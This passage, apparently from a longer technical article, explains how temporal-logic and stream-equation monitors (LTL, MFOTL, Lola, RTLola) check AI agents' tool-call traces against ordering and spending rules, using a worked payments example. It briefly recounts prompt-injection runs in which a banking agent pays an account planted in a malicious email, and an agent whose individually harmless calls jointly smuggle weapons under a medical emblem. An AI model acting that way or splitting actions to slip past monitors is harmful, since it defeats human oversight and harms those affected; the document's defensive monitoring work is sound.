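# Stream equations and temporal logic for quantitative rules on AI agents

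## What are temporal formulas and stream equations, and which agent rules need numbers?

In computer science, runtime verification means checking a running system against a written rule. A program called a monitor reads the record of what the system does, one event at a time, and reports when the record breaks the rule. Engineers have built monitors for circuits, aircraft and large data logs, and since 2025 several research groups have applied the same tools to AI agents that send email, move money and edit files.

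A monitor can only check a rule written in a formal language, where every expression has one exact meaning. Two families of language are in use. In a temporal logic, the rule is a formula about the whole run, with operators such as "always" and "once in the past". In stream runtime verification, the rule is a set of equations that work much like spreadsheet columns, where each row is an event and each entry is computed from other entries in the same row or nearby rows. Temporal logic was developed to reason about the order of events, and Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known form for computer programs in 1977. The designers of the stream languages also wanted to compute numbers from a run. Agent rules need both, since they may require approval before an action or limit total spending.

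### Agents, traces and monitors

A tool-using agent is a language model with access to functions that act on the outside world. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model that selects which functions to call, with what arguments and in what order. Each request to run a function is a tool call, such as transfer(A, 200). The trace is the ordered list of recorded steps, mainly calls and their results. The monitor reads only the trace, so it has no access to the model's internal reasoning.

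Many guardrails for agents check each tool call by itself, which is simpler than checking a sequence but can miss violations that span several calls. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) write that "a single tool call rarely violates anything". In their example, an agent that plans medical evacuations requests the protective medical marking for a flight, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest so that a free-text field mentions ammunition, and then sends the aircraft over the line. Each step passes when checked by itself, even though the full sequence puts weapons on an aircraft under a medical emblem.

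A monitor's designer has to decide what counts as one event. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also attaches each result to the call that produced it, so that "the next event" means the agent's next action. The choice also affects timing, because one call can make several facts true at once. The evacuation study warns that a monitor that spreads those facts over successive time steps stretches every time window in its rules.

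### A payments agent with four rules

Suppose an agent can look up payees and transfer money, under four rules:

- R1: the session total may not exceed 500.
- R2: the agent may make at most three transfers in any 60 minutes.
- R3: transfers go only to payees that an earlier lookup returned.
- R4: at most 300 may go to any one payee.

The trace below has nine events, and every transfer in it succeeds. The three columns of running figures come from addition and counting.

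| Minute | Event | Session total | Total to this payee | Transfers in last 60 min | First break of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lookup returns A | 0 | | 0 | |
| 5 | lookup returns B | 0 | | 0 | |
| 10 | transfer A 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | |
| 20 | transfer B 150 | 350 | 150 | 2 | |
| 90 | transfer A 120 | 470 | 320 | 1 | R4 |
| 100 | transfer C 10 | 480 | 10 | 2 | R3 |
| 110 | transfer B 15 | 495 | 165 | 3 | |
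| 120 | transfer B 5 | 500 | 170 | 4 | R2 |
| 200 | transfer B 1 | 501 | 171 | 1 | R1 |

The transfer of 120 at minute 90 breaks R4 because A has already received 200, and this brings A's total to 320. At minute 100 the agent breaks R3 by paying C, whom no lookup ever returned. The transfer at minute 120 breaks R2 because R2 allows three transfers in an hour and this is the fourth, after those at minutes 90, 100 and 110. It also brings the session total to exactly 500, which R1 permits. R1 breaks at minute 200, when a transfer of 1 brings the total to 501. No two transfers are exactly 60 minutes apart, so the results are the same whether or not the window includes its endpoint. A gate, which is a monitor that can refuse a call beforehand, would have stopped the payment at minute 90 and so changed the later totals.

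The transfers that break R2 and R1 move 5 and 1. Nothing about either call would look suspicious to a checker with no memory.

### Temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from basic statements that are true or false at each event, such as "this event is a transfer". Ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if-then) combine these statements, and temporal operators relate one event to others. Five temporal operators are enough for what follows. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) explains the past operators in plain language, and *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines both past and future operators exactly.

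| Operator | Holds at an event when | In the payments trace |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds now and at every later event | "always (lookup or transfer)" holds at minute 0 |
| previous φ | φ held at the event just before | "previous lookup" holds at minute 10 and fails at minute 20 |
| once φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier event | "once transfer" holds from minute 10 on |
| φ since ψ | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every event after that | "transfer since lookup" holds at minute 100 |
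| φ until ψ | ψ holds now or will hold later, and φ holds from now up to the event before that | "lookup until transfer" holds at minute 0 |

The two sides of "since" are easy to mix up. *Maris* (2025), which describes a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of agents, reverses them in its syntax table.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a typical LTL rule for agents. Its running example is an email and payments assistant, which must send nothing after the user revokes access. The formula is "always (send → not once revoke)", where the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether a revocation has happened yet.

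Rules about the future are harder to monitor. Elkoussy and Perez give the example that a citation must eventually follow every search. The agent might still cite at a later step, so the monitor cannot declare a violation before the run ends. R1 to R4 avoid this problem because they are safety properties, which are rules whose violations are always visible after finitely many events. Operators about the past are enough for safety properties in LTL. Basin and colleagues recall the known result that every such property can be written as "always β", where β refers only to the present and the past.

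LTL cannot, however, distinguish between payees. Its closest formula to R3 is "always (transfer → once lookup)", and the payments trace satisfies that formula at all nine events, including the payment to C, because some lookup came before every transfer. We could write separate statements for each payee ("transfer to A", "lookup returned A") if the list of payees were known in advance, but it isn't known for an agent that finds its payees as it goes.

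Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds what is missing. Its basic statements take arguments, as in transfer(p, a). Variables such as p stand for data values, the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" range over those values, and any temporal operator can carry a time bound that refers to the events' timestamps. R3 becomes:

```
ALWAYS  FORALL p, a.  transfer(p, a)  IMPLIES  ONCE returned(p)
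```

The formula means that at every event, for every payee p and amount a, if the agent transfers a to p, then a lookup has at some point returned p. It fails at minute 100 for p = C and a = 10. A monitor usually searches for such failures directly. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL. MonPoly takes the negated rule, here "transfer(p, a) and not once returned(p)", and prints the values that make it true, so the user learns which payee caused the violation and when it happened.

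Adding the time bound [0,60] to ONCE, with timestamps in minutes, requires the lookup to be at most an hour old. Every transfer from minute 90 onward would then violate the rule, because the agent looked up A and B only at minutes 0 and 5.

Rules like R3 catch real attacks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues describe two recorded runs of a banking agent from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents through planted instructions. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears among the past transactions in the honest run, but only in the text of a malicious email in the attacked run. When they replaced a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer with one that flagged only transfers to unknown payees, false alarms on honest banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to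 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 honest runs, but across 700 honest banking runs pooled from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

MFOTL as Basin and colleagues defined it in 2008 can test whether two values are equal or whether one is smaller, but it cannot express "the sum of all amounts so far". Later versions add aggregation operators for this purpose. The MonPoly paper's example uses one, SUM, to require that no user withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days, which is R4 with a time window.

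### A stream equation

D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *LOLA*, introduced the stream style in 2005 for monitoring circuits and embedded systems. A stream is a sequence of values, one per event. Input streams carry what the monitor observes, and each output stream has a defining equation. For R1, let the input stream "amount" hold the sum transferred at each event, or 0 if the event is a lookup:

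```
total = total[-1, 0] + amount
trigger total > 500
```

The expression total[-1, 0], called an offset, gives the value of "total" one position earlier, or 0 at the first event. On the payments trace, "total" takes the values 0, 0, 200, 350, 470, 480, 495, 500 and 501, which match the third column of the table above. A trigger reports a violation whenever its condition becomes true, here at minute 200. RTLola, a descendant of Lola for systems whose inputs arrive at irregular times, uses the same terms. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues, 2026) uses RTLola to warn when a drone is close to an obstacle and getting closer.

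Order rules fit into equations as well. "Once lookup" is the stream

```
seen = lookup or seen[-1, false]
```

which becomes true at the first lookup and stays true. D'Angelo and colleagues state that Lola's expressiveness "surpasses temporal logics". For LTL that is easy to believe, given that an equation can count and a plain LTL formula has only true and false to work with. MFOTL is a harder comparison. A Lola specification has a fixed list of streams, while R3 concerns payees whose names nobody knows when writing the rule.

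### Order, quantity and matching

The four rules fall into three types, based on what a monitor has to store. An order rule depends on the order in which different kinds of event occurred. A quantity rule depends on a count or a sum. A data-matching rule depends on whether a value in one call recurs in another.

| Rule | Order | Quantity | Data matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | | sum over the session | |
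| R2 | | count over 60 minutes | |
| R3 | lookup before transfer | | same payee in both |
| R4 | | sum over the session | a separate sum for each payee |

R3 and R4 each fall under two headings, as rules often do in practice. Published classifications make similar distinctions. Elkoussy and Perez score ordering, call counts and argument matching in separate layers, and Xiao and colleagues separate "structural" tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, from "numeric" tests on counts and totals. Order is an important category, since all seven models tested in Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark of multi-step workflows did worst on the layer that scores the overall sequence of calls.

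Quantity rules are common, though, once agents spend money. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for language models. Each of its spending rules triggers certain actions when a user's spend crosses a threshold within a time window, such as an email at 90% of the monthly allowance and a block at 100%. The payment policies in the benchmark *APort Vault* (2026) combine lists of permitted recipients with caps per transaction and per day. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, allows spending limits for each vendor, as in R4, and can require review of an agent's first payment. Such rules meet a practical need, since *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran a budget.

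Such a rule must also specify which events count. In *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, the daily total includes only payments that went through, so a request that never led to payment doesn't reduce the allowance. The payments example follows the same convention.

LTL can handle numbers only indirectly. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that past-time LTL has no numeric aggregation, so a rate over a rolling window needs either a finite encoding or a richer language. It names stream languages and MFOTL with aggregation as the natural candidates. R1 has a finite encoding if amounts are whole numbers, but the formula would be impractical to write or review because the monitor has to distinguish 502 cases: each total from 0 to 500, plus one state for "over the limit".

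Xiao and colleagues use a more convenient method. Their monitor keeps counters outside the logic and gives the formula only the result of a comparison, such as whether the number of calls so far is at most N. R1 then becomes "always total_ok". This formula is short because the counter does the addition, so readers also have to read the counter's definition to know what the rule requires. A stream equation puts that definition in the specification itself.

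This suggests using formulas for order and matching, and equations for quantities. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing MonPoly. In their view, the stream languages TeSSLa and RTLola are strong on numeric computation but weaker at matching arbitrary payee and recipient names across events. They did not test this. There is also some evidence against a sharp split. MonPoly's SUM operator can compute a sum per user, and Finkbeiner and colleagues show an RTLola stream that keeps a separate count for each identifier it meets, which is close to what R4 needs. So both styles may be able to state all four rules. The open questions are which style suits which kind of rule, how hard the result is to read as a statement of the rule, and how much anyone can prove about a set of such rules before an agent runs under them.

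## How does a Lola specification compute a verdict from a trace?

Lola, the first stream language, came out of hardware testing. Engineers simulated a circuit, recorded the value of every signal at every clock step, and ran monitors over the recording. *Online and Offline Stream Runtime Verification of Synchronous Systems* (Sánchez, 2018) supplies the proofs that the 2005 Lola paper left out. *Runtime Monitoring with Lola* (Schirmer, 2016) applies the language to unmanned aircraft.

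The signals in such a circuit all change on one clock, so every Lola stream has exactly one value per step. In the payments example, each event is one step, regardless of how many minutes pass between events. This is enough for R1, but R2 has a 60-minute window, so it needs the later languages with timed events.

Lustre, the best known of the stream-equation programming languages that came before Lola, is used to write synchronous systems. It computes each output from inputs at the same step or earlier ones, because a running system cannot use an input that has not arrived. A specification only describes a run, and it may concern later events, as in "a citation must follow every search". Lola therefore allows references to later positions, so the monitor sometimes has to delay its answer.

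The monitoring tool most similar to Lola was Eagle, in which a monitor is a set of recursively defined logical formulas. Lola's equations can return numbers as well as truth values. Sánchez compares how the two tools express the property that a condition holds in at least a given share of events. The Eagle version is a recursive rule that carries two counters as parameters and tests them at the end of the trace. In Lola, one equation counts the events where the condition holds, another counts all events, and a third compares their ratio with the required share.

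### R1 as a complete specification

D’Angelo and colleagues build every expression from a few parts:

- a constant, such as 500 or false
- the name of a stream, which stands for its value at the current position
- a function applied to other expressions, such as +, > or "and", with if-then-else among them
- an offset e[i, c], such as total[-1, 0]; a positive i refers to a later position, and the default c then applies past the end of the trace

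Only the offset involves time, and the functions can work on any type of data. Sánchez regards this separation of time from data as the fundamental idea of the approach.

In the concrete syntax that Schirmer uses, which declares a type for each stream, R1 looks like this:

```
input  int  amount
const  int  limit := 500
output int  total := total[-1, 0] + amount
output bool over  := total > limit
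trigger over
```

The last column of the table below belongs to a different equation, explained after it.

| Minute | amount | total[-1, 0] | total | over | total_fwd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (default) | 0 | false | 501 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | 501 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 | false | 501 |
| 20 | 150 | 200 | 350 | false | 301 |
| 90 | 120 | 350 | 470 | false | 151 |
| 100 | 10 | 470 | 480 | false | 31 |
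| 110 | 15 | 480 | 495 | false | 21 |
| 120 | 5 | 495 | 500 | false | 6 |
| 200 | 1 | 500 | 501 | true | 1 |

Since "total" never falls, "over" would stay true at every event after minute 200, including harmless lookups. The trigger condition "over and not over[-1, false]" would report only the event that breaks the rule.

The column total_fwd comes from the equation total_fwd := total_fwd[+1, 0] + amount, which adds the amounts from the end of the trace backward. Schirmer shows the same pair of sums on the input 1, 2, 3. Both give the correct total, but the forward-looking sum places it at the first event, and the monitor cannot compute it until the run is over. A budget rule written that way would record the overspend at minute 0, but only after the agent had finished.

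### Temporal operators as equations

Each temporal operator from the previous section has a one-line equation. The default is true for "always" and false for the other operators. In the table, the output stream y holds the operator's value at each event.

| Operator | Equation |
|---|---|
| previous φ | y = φ[-1, false] |
| once φ | y = φ or y[-1, false] |
| φ since ψ | y = ψ or (φ and y[-1, false]) |
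| φ until ψ | y = ψ or (φ and y[+1, false]) |
| always φ | y = φ and y[+1, true] |

*Declarative Stream Runtime Verification (hLola)* (2020) describes a library that implements Lola inside the programming language Haskell, and the equations for the past operators come from that library. In the equation for "since", "φ since ψ" holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held at the previous event. The equation for "until" is the same, except that it refers to the next event instead of the previous one.

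Havelund and Roşu evaluated past operators this way before Lola. Their paper *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* turns past-time LTL formulas into monitors whose running time grows linearly with the length of the trace. Such a monitor needs the current event and the truth values from the previous event. Lola uses the same scheme but can also store numbers.

The default value decides what happens at the edge of the trace. With the default false, an "until" whose ψ never arrives is false. If we write true instead, the equation treats the unfinished obligation as met. The choice matters for "previous" too. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, define "previous φ" at the first event as the value of φ at that event, whereas the equation above makes it false. Their version needs a stream that marks the first event, which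 is first = false[-1, true]:

```
y = if first then φ else φ[-1, false]
```

A Lola stream also gives a verdict at every event, while LTL monitors often give a single verdict for the whole run, evaluated at its first event. If φ is false, true, true over three events, the stream for "always φ" is also false, true, true, because φ holds from the second event on. Such an LTL monitor would report only the first value. Kallwies and colleagues point out that verdicts for each event show where a breach happened and allow monitoring to continue after it, which is useful when one bad call does not end an agent's session.

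Changing the data type turns a logical operator into a counter. Gorostiaga and Sánchez put two equations of the same shape side by side:

```
always_p = p and always_p[-1, true]
count_p  = one_p + count_p[-1, 0]
```

Here one_p is 1 when p holds and 0 otherwise. The stream always_p records whether p has held at every event so far, and count_p records how many times it has held. When p is "transfer", count_p reaches 7 at minute 200 of the payments trace.

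Counters can also express rules that LTL cannot. D'Angelo and colleagues give the example of a property requiring that the number of a's never fall below the number of b's. If a is an approval and b a payment, each approval covers only one payment under this property, whereas the LTL rule "payment → once approval" would let a single approval cover any number of payments. Their equation adds 1 for an a, subtracts 1 for a b, and leaves the count unchanged if both occur together. They also state that Lola with only true-or-false streams cannot express such properties. The paper's trigger fires when the count is at most 0, which would wrongly report a run with equal numbers of a's and b's; the condition should be "less than 0". R1 has a similar boundary at minute 120, where a trigger with ≥ instead of > would reject a total of exactly 500.

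### Equations with no solution, or too many

A Lola specification is a system of equations in the ordinary mathematical sense. On a trace of nine events, the equation for "total" stands for nine equations, one per position:

```
total(0) = 0 + amount(0)
total(1) = total(0) + amount(1)
...
total(8) = total(7) + amount(8)
```

An evaluation model assigns values to all the output streams so that these equations all hold. The definition does not specify an order of computation. D'Angelo and colleagues call a specification well-defined if it has exactly one evaluation model for every input.

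Some specifications fail this test. The equation s = s is true whatever value s has, so it has many solutions. The equation s = not s has none. Bozzelli and Sánchez (2015), in *Foundations of Boolean Stream Runtime Verification*, call these failures under-definedness and over-definedness, and one specification can show both on different inputs. The author of R1 could get there by forgetting the offset:

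```
total = total + amount
```

Any number satisfies this equation at a lookup, where the amount is 0, but no number satisfies it at a transfer of 200. In Lola, such a line relates two values at the same position, though programmers read it as an instruction to update a variable.

Checking well-definedness directly is hard, and Sánchez notes that no algorithm can do it in general for rich data types. Lola uses a stricter condition that a program can check from the text of the equations. The dependency graph has one node for each stream. If the equation for s mentions t at offset k, the graph has an arrow from s to t with weight k, and a mention without an offset counts as offset 0. A closed walk follows arrows and returns to the node where it began, and it may pass through the same node several times. A specification is well-formed if no closed walk has total weight zero. Every well-formed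 specification is well-defined.

In R1, "over" points to "total" with weight 0, "total" points to "amount" with weight 0, and "total" points to itself with weight −1. The only closed walks go around that loop one or more times, so their weights are −1, −2 and so on, and R1 passes. The equations s = s and s = not s each have a loop of weight 0, as does R1 without the offset. A pair such as a = b and b = a also has a closed walk of weight 0, although neither equation uses its own stream.

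The condition has to cover closed walks that combine several loops. For example, s = s[-1, 0] + s[+1, 0] has one loop of weight −1 and another of weight +1. Neither weight is zero, but a walk around both loops has total weight zero. This reflects a real circularity, since the value at position 3 depends on the value at position 4, which depends on the value at position 3.

Sánchez's proof uses the same idea, with a graph that has one node for every stream at every position of a particular trace. If a value depended on itself, the arrows would lead from its node back to itself, and the position shifts along that path would add up to zero. The path would then appear in the dependency graph as a closed walk of weight zero. If there is no such walk, no value depends on itself, so we can compute the values one by one in an order where each depends only on values already computed.

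The check rejects some harmless specifications. For example, it rejects s = s and not s because the loop has weight 0, even though the equation has exactly one solution, false. The check takes little compute even for large graphs. It only has to confirm that, in each group of streams that refer to one another, directly or through others, the cycles all have positive weight or all have negative weight.

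### The online algorithm

An online monitor works while the system runs, so it does not know how long the trace will be. D'Angelo and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps two collections of equations. The resolved store R holds equations with a known value on the right, such as total(3) = 350. The unresolved store U holds the rest. At each event the monitor does the following:

1. It adds the new input values to R.
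2. It writes out every output equation for the current position and adds it to U.
3. It simplifies the equations in U by substituting values from R and applying rules such as "true and e is e". An equation that reduces to a single value moves to R. If that value is true and the stream is a trigger, the monitor reports a violation.
4. It deletes from R every value that no later equation can refer to.

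For R1, at minute 90, which is position 4, the monitor adds amount(4) = 120 to R and total(4) = total(3) + amount(4) to U. R already contains total(3) = 350, so the new equation reduces to total(4) = 470 and moves to R. The equation for "total" refers back only one position, so the monitor then deletes total(3) and keeps only one number from one event to the next.

Forward offsets give U more to do. Take "lookup until transfer" on the same trace:

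```
u = transfer or (lookup and u[+1, false])
```

The event at minute 0 is a lookup, so the equation reduces to u(0) = u(1) and stays in U. At minute 5 the monitor adds u(1) = u(2). The transfer at minute 10 makes u(2) true, and substitution then makes u(1) and u(0) true. The verdict for minute 0 is correct but arrives two events late.

A Lola monitor may not reach a verdict until the trace ends. In a seven-step example from D'Angelo and colleagues, φ holds from position 2 to the end and ψ never holds after position 0. From position 2 onward, the equation for "φ until ψ" therefore reduces at each position to the value at the next position. The trace ends at position 6, where the default value false applies, and the monitor then resolves positions 2 through 6 to false at once.

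### When memory stays bounded

An agent session may have thousands of events, so it matters whether U can keep growing. D'Angelo and colleagues call a specification efficiently monitorable if the memory the algorithm needs does not depend on the length of the trace. They prove that a well-formed specification is efficiently monitorable if its dependency graph has no positive-weight cycle.

The reason is that without positive cycles, there is a limit to how far ahead any value can depend on the trace. A stream's look-ahead distance is the largest total weight of any walk that starts there, or 0 if that is negative. A value with look-ahead distance d is resolved at most d events after its own position. Forward offsets therefore keep memory bounded as long as they do not create a positive cycle. One of the paper's examples has a chain of offsets +4, +2 and +1, so values in one stream can take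 up to seven steps to resolve. Part of that chain lies on a cycle, but the cycle also includes an offset of −7, which brings its total weight to −1, so memory stays bounded.

Kallwies (2024), in *Synchronous Stream Runtime Verification with Uncertainties and Assumptions*, adds that the result assumes each value fits in a fixed amount of space. A running total normally does, but if a stream's value is the set of all payees seen so far, that set can grow without limit even though the monitor stores only one such set.

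A cleverer algorithm would not remove the problem in general. Kallwies gives a specification that, in terms of the payments agent, marks every transfer that a revocation later follows:

```
later_revoke = revoke or later_revoke[+1, false]
marked       = transfer and later_revoke
```

Until a revocation arrives, any monitor that must eventually report "marked" for every event has to remember which events were transfers. That record can grow to the length of the trace.

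Often the author can rewrite the rule. D'Angelo and colleagues show this with the requirement that every request must receive a grant before the trace ends, which has the same form as the rule that a citation must follow every search. The direct version looks ahead:

```
reqgrant = if request then evgrant else true
evgrant  = grant or evgrant[+1, false]
trigger not reqgrant
```

The stream evgrant is true if a grant occurs now or later. Its loop has weight +1, so the theorem gives no bound, and in fact each event without a grant adds another unresolved equation. The rewritten version keeps a flag:

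```
waitgrant = not grant and (request or waitgrant[-1, false])
ended     = false[+1, true]
trigger ended and waitgrant
```

A request sets the flag and a grant clears it. The stream "ended" reads one position ahead in a stream that is always false, with a default of true past the end of the trace, so "ended" is true only at the last event. The loop on waitgrant has weight −1, and the monitor needs to remember only one truth value from the past. If an agent makes a search and then a thousand other calls without a citation, the look-ahead version accumulates about a thousand unresolved equations, while the flag version still stores one bit.

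Both versions detect the same faulty runs but report violations at different positions. Suppose the agent searches at the second and fifth events and never cites anything. The look-ahead version marks both searches, but only once the run is over. The flag version reports a single violation at the last event and does not identify the searches. Identifying them would require another stream, such as one that stores the position of the oldest open request.

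Neither version rules out one grant answering several requests. Bozzelli and Sánchez tighten the rule with two counters. The number of grants may never exceed the number of requests, and the two counts must be equal at the end. The offsets still point backward, so the number of stored values stays fixed.

The restriction on positive cycles does not apply to a recorded trace. Sánchez shows how to evaluate any well-formed specification with a series of forward and backward passes over the log, saving the computed streams between passes. Memory use does not depend on the trace's length, and the number of passes grows at most linearly with the specification's size. An auditor who checks an agent's logs overnight could therefore use the look-ahead version to learn which searches went uncited.

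### The 2005 case studies

D'Angelo and colleagues tested Lola on two circuit designs, using simulation traces and rules from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. They translated the rules into Lola by hand from SystemVerilog Assertions, an industry language for stating properties of circuits.

| | Memory controller | PCI bus master |
|---|---|---|
| Input streams | 13 | 15 |
| Computed streams | 21 intermediate, 15 output | 161 output |
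| Triggers | 15 | 87 |
| Positive cycles | 3, left in place | 3, removed by rewriting |
| Seconds per million simulation steps | 33.70 | 467.98 |

The controller's rules required, for example, that certain signals never be active together and that certain signals stay stable for three or four cycles. Each of the three positive cycles in its specification's dependency graph encoded an "until". For the PCI bus, a standard connection between computer components, the researchers planted bugs in the circuit, and Lola reported many violations on the longest trace.

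The slower specification took about half a millisecond per step on a 2005 computer. A language model usually needs much longer to produce a tool call, so the time spent evaluating equations is unlikely to be an obstacle for agents. The study provides less evidence about memory, because it reports only running times and the controller's specification ran with its positive cycles still in place. The PCI example does show that people could remove such cycles by hand from a specification with more than a hundred streams, but the paper leaves automatic rewriting to future work.

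## How do RTLola and TeSSLa handle events that arrive at irregular times?

Lola requires each stream to have one value at every step. This suits a clocked circuit, but an agent makes tool calls at irregular times. The payments trace has nine events in 200 minutes, with gaps of 5 to 80 minutes, and each event carries only part of the data. For example, a lookup has no amount.

Lola can still process such a trace if the author fills in the missing values. The specification of R1 used an amount of 0 for each lookup, which doesn't affect a sum but does change an average. The seven transfers average about 71.6, but a Lola stream that divides the total by the number of steps gives about 55.7, because it counts the two lookups as transfers of 0.

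Offsets are a bigger obstacle for R2, because they count steps and R2 is about minutes. The last hour contains the three previous events at minute 120, but none of them at minute 200. Running Lola with one step per minute would make offsets measure time, but the monitor would take 201 steps to process nine events, and two transfers in the same minute would have to share a step. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) rejects running all streams at the rate of the fastest one because it wastes memory and processing time. Its example is an online shop, where reviews of one product may arrive seconds apart and reviews of another months apart.

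RTLola and TeSSLa both put a timestamp on every event and let a stream have no value at some events. RTLola adds annotations and time windows to Lola's equations. TeSSLa instead builds a new language from six small operators.

### When RTLola computes a value

Every RTLola stream has a pacing type, either event-based or periodic, which determines when the monitor computes a new value. An event-based stream gets a new value when particular inputs do, and a periodic stream gets one at a fixed rate, whether or not any input has arrived (*Two Ways to See the Future*, 2026). The annotation @tool gives a stream a new value whenever the input "tool" gets one, and @1s gives it one every second.

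A condition can narrow this further. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2025), in *Active Monitoring with RTLola*, count a drone's high-altitude readings this way, and the same pattern counts transfers when all tool calls arrive on one input stream:

```
input tool : String
output transfers
  eval @tool when tool == "transfer"
  with transfers.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1
```

The last line is Lola's transfers[-1, 0] + 1 in a longer notation, except that the offset now refers to the previous value of "transfers", however many lookups came in between. On the payments trace, the stream takes the values 1 to 7 at the seven transfers and has no value at the lookups.

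Combining streams that have values at different times takes more care. Suppose the input "looked" carries the minute of each lookup, "sent" carries the minute of each transfer, and a rule requires some lookup in the hour before every transfer. An author might write:

```
output age := sent - looked
trigger age > 60
```

Without an annotation, the monitor computes "age" only when both inputs receive a value at the same event. No event is both a lookup and a transfer, so "age" never gets a value and the trigger never fires. RTLola accepts this specification, although it checks nothing. The repair uses an operator called hold, which returns a stream's latest value regardless of its age, or a default if there is none yet:

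```
output age @sent := sent - looked.hold(or: -1000)
trigger age > 60
```

Now "age" is 5, 15, 85, 95, 105, 115 and 195 at the seven transfers, and the trigger fires at every transfer from minute 90 on.

*Pacing Types for Asynchronous Stream Equations* (Kohn, Correnson and colleagues, 2026) warns against overusing hold, since it keeps supplying a value even if the source stopped long ago. That is harmless in a rule about age, but a rule that compares a transfer with an old account balance could give a wrong result without any warning.

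Their main subject is annotations that contradict each other. If the author keeps @sent but refers to "looked" directly, the monitor must produce a value at every transfer using a stream that has no value at that time. The type checker therefore tests whether the annotation on the referring stream implies that the other stream has a value. A standard logic solver can test this because the annotations are formulas made of input names, "and" and "or". Here "sent implies looked" fails, so RTLola rejects the specification.

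Kohn and colleagues prove that, for a core of the language, every specification that passes the check has at least one solution for every possible input. They verified the proof with the proof checker Rocq. The theorem doesn't expose the mistake in the first version of "age", because a stream that is always empty is a consistent solution. To catch that mistake, an author has to test the rule on a trace that should violate it.

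According to *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, event-based and periodic streams can never refer to each other directly, because an input may not arrive exactly on a tick. A periodic stream has to use hold or a sliding window to read an event-based one. RTLola also compares the streams' "when" conditions. If one stream has values only for transfers above 200, a stream with values for all transfers above 100 cannot refer to it directly. No algorithm can decide for arbitrary conditions whether one implies another, so the checker mostly compares their text and may reject some that are fine.

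### R2 at every transfer

R2 allows three transfers in any 60 minutes. A transfer breaks it exactly when the transfer three places earlier is also within those 60 minutes, so the monitor can compare two timestamps and does not have to count anything:

```
input sent : Int
output span := sent - sent.offset(by: -3).defaults(to: -1000)
trigger span <= 60 "fourth transfer within 60 minutes"
```

The default of −1000 stands for a moment long before the run, so that the first three transfers pass.

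| Transfer at minute | Minute of the transfer three earlier | span | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1000 (default) | 1010 | |
| 20 | −1000 (default) | 1020 | |
| 90 | −1000 (default) | 1090 | |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | |
| 110 | 20 | 90 | |
| 120 | 90 | 30 | broken |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | |

The monitor reports the violation at minute 120, as soon as the fourth transfer happens. It stores three earlier timestamps, a number RTLola calculates in advance from the largest offset in the equations. In *StreamLAB*, Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues subtract timestamps in a similar way to calculate a drone's speed from two successive positions.

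This method works because R2 limits the number of transfers. A rule such as "at most 300 in any 60 minutes" may involve two transfers or two hundred, so no fixed offset covers it.

### Sliding windows and their memory

For such rules RTLola has sliding windows, which combine all the values from the last stretch of time. R2 written with a window looks like this:

```
input amount : Int
output recent @600s := amount.aggregate(over: 3600s, using: count)
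trigger recent > 3
```

Every ten minutes, "recent" counts the transfers of the past hour. Replacing "count" with "sum" gives the amount spent in that hour. The variant over_exactly would be a mistake here because it returns a default value until a full hour has passed, so an agent could make ten transfers in its first half hour without triggering a report at the time. A window can also cover everything so far. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses such a window in an event-based stream. In its notation, R1's running total would be amount.aggregate(over_discrete: all, using: sum).

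Nobody knows in advance how many transfers an hour will contain, so if a monitor stores them all, its memory use has no fixed limit. RTLola avoids this by splitting the window into panes, each as long as the time between two ticks. With ticks every ten minutes, an hour has six panes, and the monitor stores one count for each. Each transfer adds 1 to the current pane's count. At each tick, the monitor adds up the six counts, then drops the oldest.

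Suppose the monitor started five minutes before the first lookup, so that it ticks at minutes 5, 15, 25 and so on. At minute 125 it holds these numbers, with a second row for a monitor that sums the amounts:

| Pane | 65–75 | 75–85 | 85–95 | 95–105 | 105–115 | 115–125 | Whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Amount | 0 | 0 | 120 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 150 |

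Six numbers are enough no matter how many transfers the agent makes in the hour. The result is also exact, because the window begins and ends at the edges of panes. The 2017 version of RTLola also allowed windows in event-based streams, where a window can begin in the middle of a pane. The monitor then cannot separate that pane's recent values from those too old to count. The type system in the StreamLAB version permits time windows only in periodic streams.

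Panes work only for aggregates that a monitor can assemble from partial results. The StreamLAB paper states the requirement with three functions and a neutral element:

- a function m that turns one value into a summary
- an associative function r that combines two summaries into one
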